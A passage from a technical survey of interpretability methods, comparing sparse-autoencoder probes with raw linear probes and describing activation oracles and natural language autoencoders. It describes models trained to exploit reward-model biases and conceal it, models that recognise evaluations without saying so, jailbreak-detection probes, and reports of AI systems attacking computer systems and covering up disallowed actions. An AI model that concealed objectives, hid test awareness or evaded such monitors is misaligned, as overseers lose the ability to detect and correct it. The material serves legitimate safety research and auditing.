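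The saving in data is smaller than it looks, because choosing the latents also uses the labels. Suppose we have two positive and two negative examples, and each irrelevant latent is active on a random 10% of texts. The chance that such a latent is active on both positives and neither negative is 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.81%. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, about 130 would separate the four examples perfectly by chance.

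Rewriting activations as SAE features can also remove information the probe needs. In the small example above, suppose the property is the sign of 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂, which equals 0.1 for this activation. A linear probe on h can read this property, but no probe on z = (0, 0, 2) can, because that component lies entirely in ε. SAE training discards such small components because they contribute little to the squared error, whether or not they matter to the analyst.

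An SAE's dictionary may also lack a feature for the wanted concept. In the forum post *making linear probes interpretable*, a probe to distinguish American from Chinese cars failed because the SAE had not learned suitable features. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar case in a physics model. A linear probe on all 256 coordinates predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that property. Probing SAE features may lose little accuracy for common categories. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), most probes on image models' SAE latents were over 85% accurate at sorting pictures into 100 classes.

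### Whether a raw probe must do at least as well

Contrary to a common argument, an SAE probe could beat a linear probe on raw activations, even on data like the training set, because σ is nonlinear. Without σ, it could not, since a purely linear step never helps a linear probe that has enough data, as explained earlier.

But σ is nonlinear, so an SAE probe has the same form as an MLP probe whose first layer is already fixed. The circle of weekdays described earlier shows what this adds. No straight line in the plane of the circle separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. Now give an SAE one latent per day:

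z_k = ReLU(c cos(2πk/7) + s sin(2πk/7) − 0.7)

where (c, s) is the day's position on the circle. On day k itself, the latent is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. On the neighbouring days it is ReLU(0.62 − 0.7) = 0, and it is also 0 on all others. Adding the latents for Monday, Wednesday and Friday gives 0.3 on those three days and 0 on the rest, so a linear probe on the latents succeeds where a linear probe on the raw plane must fail.

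We can also ask how well an SAE probe can copy a raw one. Substituting h = ĥ + ε into the raw probe's score gives

w · h + b = (w · d₁)z₁ + … + (w · d_m)z_m + w · ε + constant

A probe on all m latents can therefore copy any linear probe on the raw activations except for the term w · ε. A probe on only k latents also lacks the terms for the latents it leaves out. Raw-activation probes and latent probes can each do things the other can't, and experiments are needed to find out which limitation matters more.

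The evidence suggests that the encoder's nonlinearity seldom helps probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared five methods on raw activations, including MLPs and decision trees, and logistic regression most often performed best, so a nonlinear step had little to add on their tasks. Tillman and Mossing compared probes on latents with probes on the values the encoder computes just before applying its nonlinearity, σ. The two performed about equally well when they took each value's maximum over a text's tokens.

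### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an address is in Manhattan and whether one sentence follows logically from another. In their main experiments, they used activations from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection with dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents.

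They compared SAE probes with five methods on raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components
- nearest neighbours, which labels an example like the training examples closest to it
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- an MLP with one to three hidden layers

The team tested whether SAE probes help an analyst who already has these five methods. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added. Adding a candidate can lower the test AUROC. If logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation but 0.88 on test, the analyst will pick the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on test.

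With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The team had expected this, since there is little room to improve on a raw probe when data is plentiful, so they tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
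| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | no average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | no average gain |
| Distribution shift | eight tasks with altered test data | often worse than logistic regression |

Under label noise and distribution shift, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so selecting by validation score makes little sense. In these two conditions, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The results for the first three conditions also held in Llama-3.1-8B.

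SAE probes won on individual datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, recall being excited by wins on very noisy data, but those wins came from taking the best test score after the fact. When they chose between the methods using validation data, as an analyst would, they could not reliably tell which would perform better.

The shifted tests included translations, fictional characters in place of historical figures, and harder versions of two language benchmarks. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase. Its readable label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", did not indicate that it worked only in English.

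Progress on SAEs had not yet changed the outcome, though better dictionaries might. The team tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. Dictionary size hardly mattered, but SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, which is consistent with lost information being part of the problem.

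### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE probes could recognise harmful requests even when they came with a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to get past a model's refusals. They expected SAE probes to have an advantage on this task because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would ignore the quirks of particular jailbreaks and so work on new ones.

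The training set had 4,046 prompts, some of which contained one of four jailbreaks. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources and included two jailbreaks absent from training. It also had harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that only asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. All probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. A probe on the best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they did nearly as well as the raw probe on in-distribution data but clearly worse on the shifted set. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

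To see whether the SAE was losing information, the team trained linear probes on the reconstruction ĥ, which let the probes use every latent. These scored only 0.002 below the raw probe on test data like the training set, but 0.048 below it on the shifted set. The SAE had therefore lost information that mattered on the shifted set, and an analyst who tested it only on familiar data would have missed the loss.

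Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, which they could not distinguish between. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE may lack some of the concepts it needs. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues as clearly as the true signal, in which case limiting the probe to a few latents would not favour the signal. The raw probe was almost perfect, so an SAE probe could hardly have done better, and the test provides little evidence about tasks where raw probes perform poorly. The team still gave basic SAE research a lower priority, citing its own results and negative findings from other groups.

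### Studies that favour latents

The case for SAE probes began with *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 Anthropic report by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons, using SAEs whose training data included extra biology text. On a test set translated into other languages and encodings, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. With Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better on a separate set labelled "human". The report calls these results preliminary and describes raw activations as a strong baseline.

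The advantage on translated text contrasts with the French "living room" result. The studies used different models, concepts and dictionaries. Some latents may respond to a meaning in any language, while others respond to an English phrase. Generalisation across languages therefore needs to be checked for each latent.

Tillman and Mossing also found that SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on GPT-4o, provided the SAE probes used each latent's maximum activation over all tokens. For detecting harassment, probes using as few as ten latents were competitive when training data was plentiful. Results on new kinds of data were mixed, and in two of four comparisons the SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes that had the same score on familiar data.

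Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claims, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They sum each latent's activations over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fit logistic regression to the whole dictionary. This detected toxic text in five languages with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a linear probe on the last token's activation. Probes on a few selected latents scored 0.75 to 0.80, so Gallifant and colleagues suggest that choosing a small subset discards useful signal.

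In both of these 2025 studies, however, the SAE probe read every token and the raw probe read only one. The comparison changes the input span along with the representation. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters on 60 of their datasets:

| What the SAE probe reads | Competing raw probes | Datasets where the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| maximum over all tokens | last token | 19.6% |
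| better of the two | last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

Letting the SAE probes read all tokens raised their win rate about ninefold, but letting the raw probes do the same through attention then cut that rate by more than half. Bricken and colleagues gave their raw classifier every token, but they took the maximum of each coordinate across tokens, which works poorly on raw activations for the reason explained earlier. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that converting latents to zeros and ones made their probes worse. They did not repeat the multilingual task of Gallifant and colleagues, who leave open whether the choice of task explains the disagreement.

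### Removing misleading latents

A defender of SAE probes can argue that average scores do not measure the probes' main benefit, which is that an analyst can inspect each latent in the probe and remove any that are misleading. This is much harder to do with the coordinates of a raw probe.

Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or a request for italics. Their classifier treated it as a strong sign that a prompt was harmless. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 altered prompts, the classifier judged almost all of them harmless. The classifier trained on raw activations made the same mistake, so the latent had led them to a flaw in the training data that affected both classifiers.

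The team tried to fix the flaw by removing the latent and retraining, but performance fell on several synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on the "human" set. The synthetic sets probably contained the same accidental link between formatting and harmlessness, so removing the latent took away a cue that predicted their labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to automate the removal. For three of the tasks with poor results on shifted data, they took the eight top latents, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and dropped the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and failed on the third. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift. The descriptions were also an unreliable guide to which latents to drop. In the "living room" task, the latent ranked last, described as "objects and materials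 related to scientific experiments", had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French text.

### The choice of a single layer

A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh objected that the main experiments used layer 20 for all 113 tasks, a layer picked because raw probes did best there on average. If the model represents a concept with a few features at some other layer, a sparse probe at layer 20 has few useful features to draw on, while a raw probe can still combine many weakly related cues. The commenter proposed letting each method choose among several layers. One reply conceded that the fixed layer favoured raw probes somewhat but expected it to make little difference, which the study did not test.

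The commenter also argued that even a perfect dictionary could do worse in such a comparison. Gemma-2-9B may have no feature for whether one sentence follows from another, and a complex concept may be made up of more features than the probe is allowed to use. On this view, the results show how well SAEs help detect a chosen property, but not how well they help explain how a network computes something. That seems right, though it also means a good description of the network's own features may not contain the property an analyst needs to detect.

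### Training with one to ten positive examples

Scarce data matters most when the behaviour of interest is rare. A company may have thousands of records of a model behaving well and only a few confirmed cases of it misbehaving. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the total number of examples and the class balance separately, while Tyagi and Heimersheim combined a handful of positive examples with many negative ones.

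The researchers trained probes to detect spam with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. Their SAE probes used 1,024 latents. The table shows the average improvement of the five best probes, given one to ten positive examples, when they were trained on all available negatives instead of an equal number of each class.

| Task | Negative examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at 1% false positives |
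|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1,750 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Dishonesty | 340 | 0.055 | 0.034 |

Extra negatives can help because they cover more of the variation in ordinary activations, so the probe is less likely to misclassify that variation as the rare property. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC nearly disappeared. The benefit also didn't clearly carry over to text-message spam, where the same change with one to ten positives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

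Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but generating ten or twenty times as many usually made probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated messages. SAE probes, however, kept improving at those high ratios, which fits the idea that a limited set of latents leaves less room to learn style. Tyagi and Heimersheim plot each probe's results separately and don't say whether SAE probes are better or worse overall than linear or attention probes. Their study supports collecting many negatives, but it doesn't establish an advantage for SAEs when positives are scarce.

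### Using latents to inspect data

SAEs have been most useful for revealing patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless dataset included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training, so the raw probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE.

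Kantamneni and colleagues found several more cases. One latent identified each of three news topics with an AUROC of about 0.99 because it responded to text length. Another separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, mostly by responding to punctuation, since the ChatGPT texts in that dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

A third latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, and its activations often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of the sentences where they conflicted, such as "He will can go", were labeled grammatical. The team had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those examples, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, because it had never been fitted to the wrong labels.

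A raw probe can reveal some of the same problems. The team ran the logistic-regression probe for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, looked at where it scored highest, and again found punctuation. This takes more work than inspecting SAE latents, many of which already have labels and examples on public websites. A raw probe also combines all its cues into one direction, while an SAE lists them separately, so Subhash and Josh expect this method to miss a misleading cue that is only the second or third most important.

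An analyst who wants to detect a known property already has labels, and a linear or attention probe can use them to find a direction that no SAE feature matches. The analyst can also use the SAE and the probe on different models. Smith and colleagues point out that any model with an SAE can reveal flaws in a dataset, so an analyst can check the training data with a small open model's SAE and then train a probe on the raw activations of the larger model that needs monitoring.

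## Models that describe activations in words

An SAE latent gives a number, and someone has to work out what it represents. A text reader skips this step by describing the activation in sentences. It is also the most elaborate decoder in use, because it is itself a language model, usually a copy of the model whose activations it reads. A reader with 8 billion parameters is about two million times as large as a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates. It contains knowledge of history, chemistry and what a safety test looks like before it is given any activation.

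Researchers have developed two main designs. Activation oracles answer a question about an activation, and natural language autoencoders describe an activation without a question.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. To use one, they run the target model on a text and record activations from one layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token per activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

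h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to that length, so activations from any layer have a suitable size. For example, if h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 60), the oracle receives (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). It then answers in words as any language model would.

The training questions come from three sources:

- **Hidden instructions.** A system prompt tells an assistant to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle gets activations from part of the conversation and answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
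- **Classification.** Seven existing datasets supply yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true.
- **Context prediction.** The oracle gets activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and writes the 1 to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This task needs no labels and makes up about 60% of the million training examples.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles mainly on models trained to keep a secret, asking a direct question and counting the correct answers. In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B follows an instruction hidden in an encoded string, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. Making the model continue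 a user message that begins "The secret is" still did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

The oracle can also describe the difference between two models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on narrow kinds of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and subtracted the original model's activations from the trained models' activations. An auditing agent used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the training had been about. A grader gave these guesses an average score of 2 out of 5, which means the agent identified the topic. An older tool, which needed separate tuning for each model, scored the same.

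Transluce's *Research* page lists an August 2026 report by the nonprofit on scaling activation oracles to trillion-parameter models.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for what a model privately concludes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one by training a model to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. The method works as follows:

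1. The team runs ordinary text through the frozen target model and takes an activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces one token's embedding. It writes a description z, made up of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that h came from, reads only the description. A learned linear map with a constant turns its last activation into an estimate of h.
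4. Training reduces the average squared error of this estimate:

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but gradients can't pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

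The team reports progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄, an error of 0.15 gives 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

Without further training, copies of the target model produce nonsense as verbalizers, so both the verbalizer and the reconstructor first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stops. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone brings the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to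 0.6–0.8.

The objective does not require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. With the warm start, the team found little sign that the descriptions used a private code, since paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely reduced the reconstruction score. But the warm start also means the verbalizer first learns from another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

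### Signs that a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in safety audits of Claude models before release. Among other things, they checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations without saying so. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader read the descriptions for those tokens. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that it thought it was being tested.

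By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 4% on ordinary coding transcripts from inside the company. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations.

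The 4% comes from 2 of 50 transcripts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary coding, but a rate of 26% is clearly higher. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure may sometimes flag text about evaluations rather than a belief that the model is being evaluated. The measure also missed cases on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer. It detected less awareness than the model openly stated, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion did not mention that suspicion.

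The team therefore also checked whether the measure rises and falls as expected. They added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations on six evaluations, and measured awareness rose on all six. Subtracting the vector lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within noise. The rewriting result is weaker evidence, because a measure that only tracked how test-like the wording was would show the same drop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, because a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

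### An audit of a hidden objective

The team also ran an auditing game in which an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviours of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The Haiku model's training included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

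Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed individual habits, such as a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

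The comparison with SAEs is uneven, however. Both tools were trained only on generic text, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study. When it writes "known reward model biases", the phrase could come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two. The source may not matter to an auditor, since either one reveals the secret, but it matters for understanding what the activation represents.

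The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned reward models when it was trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but only specific biases when it was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented study, search alone worked well and adding the autoencoder did not help.

### Steering with an edited description

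Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed every rabbit-related word to a mouse-related one, reconstructed both versions and took the difference:

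Δ = reconstructor(edited z) − reconstructor(original z)

They then scaled Δ and added it to the model's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, with the new line ending in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were incoherent.

Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt states that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gives an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, even though the edit did not mention any number to output. The behaviour is fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Claude's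 public interface.

### What the reader adds

The verbalizer receives only one activation from the text. By the data processing inequality, any reliable information in its description about that particular text must have come through the activation. But the network may not have made that information explicit. The verbalizer was trained on much of the internet and may have inferred it from the activation, just as a powerful decoder can extract information from the retina that the retina doesn't make explicit.

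Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most serious worry about the method is that the verbalizer can add information that isn't in the activation. For example, an activation might represent only a chemistry question with four lettered options. The verbalizer is a language model and can infer that such questions tend to come from benchmarks, so it could write that the target model recognises a test, even if the target model never made that connection. They note that linear probes and SAEs have less capacity to add information in this way.

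The best-known version of the problem is text inversion, in which the reader recovers the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text. *Activation Oracles* tests for this with models trained on invented biographies. The prompt contains only a person's name, so recovering the text cannot reveal the person's favourite food. Oracles on the open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the Haiku 3.5 oracle reached 35%. So oracles extract some information beyond the text, but not much in the open models. The biographical knowledge may also have been hard to read, since the models themselves did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about it.

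*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 oracles and attributed many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle only reconstructs the text. According to the paper, the cause is the training, which consists mostly of predicting nearby tokens. Other successes may have come from the oracle's own abilities as a language model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that relies on it can score as well as one that reads internal states. It tries to improve the training with a better set of conversations and with activations from several layers and positions.

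*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the inversion explicit. The system first reconstructs the source text from the activation, and then a separate, frozen model answers questions about the reconstruction. A person can read the reconstruction to see what an answer is based on. The method suits questions about the text's content, but it probably won't reveal a secret that the text never mentions.

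### Invented details and reworded questions

Text readers also produce plainly false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the original text and found false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject.

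These errors are easy to catch because the text is available. There is no similar record for checking claims about what the model was thinking, and their error rate may differ from that of claims about the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles by training them on question-and-answer data, and found that simply rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they tested whether an oracle could identify why the model had deliberately given a poor answer, for example, the result depended on whether they asked for the reason or asked if it was "ethical concern". Another question, about a request to bypass electronic locks, led an oracle to give a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The team used a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. But Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracles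 often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low.

A question also gives the reader a basis for inventing a plausible answer. If we ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is weak evidence. A description that mentions Russian when nobody has asked about language is stronger evidence, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer unprompted descriptions for open-ended audits.

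The Qwen3 oracles in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and when asked for specifics, they confidently made them up.

### How far the checks help

Reconstruction is a weak check on individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to show whether a given claim was true.

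Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the weakness is one of principle, because a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that it is correct. A nickname can likewise identify a person without describing them accurately. The deletion experiment supports this argument. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, so training can reward false claims that are useful. Related claims presumably help more because naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still indicates that the text is about Korean history.

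A second check is whether a claim recurs across tokens. The team compared descriptions from the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims are more likely to be true. But the descriptions aren't independent evidence. Neighbouring activations share most of their context, and the same verbalizer describes all of them, so it may make the same mistaken inference each time.

The most convincing way to check the descriptions is to corroborate them with other methods. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples. In another case, the model reported the correct result of a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492.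 The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. The team confirmed this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output.

Researchers have also begun to add controls like those for ordinary probes. As the equivalent of a control task, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives secret-keeping models unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?", and asks the oracle for the secret. The secret should play no part in these activations, so an oracle that still names it is probably guessing from its own expectations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options and averages the results to cancel out any preference for the last option. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges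 each claim in a description separately, instead of relying on the reconstruction score for the whole description, and also reads the activation with a freshly fitted linear probe.

### Tests from late 2026

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the most detailed later tests. Bazzani worked in an Anthropic programme and Mossing co-wrote the original paper, so the tests are not independent of the method's developers, but the results include several failures.

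They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and first tested whether descriptions reveal things the model cannot or will not report. They asked Qwen for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight random activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore gave Qwen information that it did not extract from the text when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model that reads the text may be the better tool for answering questions about it.

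The second test was whether a judge could tell from the autoencoder's description if a misleading hint had caused Qwen's mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, and then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the square. A changed answer meant that the hint had caused the error. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the team's changes to the method helped. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

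With training beyond those first 100 rounds, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions scored lower on identifying a book's period and on revealing the technique behind a maths answer. This is further evidence that a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more useful description.

Other changes did help. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of earlier activations. They also ended training with 50 rounds in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made such claims substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only check claims about the text, so the accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning remains unknown.

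*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), by an outside group at the University of Southern Denmark, tested autoencoders on a task they had not been trained for. The group subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained for the Taboo game and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models held out of that training. Subtraction removes much of what the two models share, including the content of the prompt, so the verbalizer has less text to reconstruct from the activations. The method requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

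### The cost of words

A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, while a linear probe computes one weighted sum. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 coordinates per activation, generating a token takes about 16 billion arithmetic operations, so a description takes about 8 trillion. The probe takes about 8,000, a billion times fewer. An oracle that answers yes or no after a 30-token prompt takes much less computation than a full description, but still about 60 million times as much as the probe.

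Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of longer transcripts, and they rule out reading every token during a model's training.

The methods also differ in how much compute they take to train. The oracle for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 GPU-hours. The reinforcement-learning stage for an autoencoder on Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller model, took 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs).

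Averaging the activations in a window and describing only the average saves compute. With windows of 64 tokens, the 10,000-token transcript needs 157 descriptions and fewer than 80,000 generated tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that the best window width depends on how widely a signal is spread. The Taboo word appeared mostly in descriptions of activations at the start of the model's reply, so averaging diluted the signal. When the model had invented a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, and wider windows helped until they extended beyond it.

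### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could have an effect immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that read activations directly are therefore more urgent.

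The team now focuses on monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute, so they are better suited to these investigations than to constant monitoring. An investigator can pick a few activations from one incident and check the descriptions against other evidence.

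## Whether a successful probe has found the right property, and whether the model uses it

Using a simple, selective probe limits how much the probe itself contributes to the result, but the probe may still have learned a different property that correlated with the right one in its training data. Even if it has found the right property, the network may never use it.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from his advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest by them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation of a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model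 must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A good probe score is evidence only that the first condition is met.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

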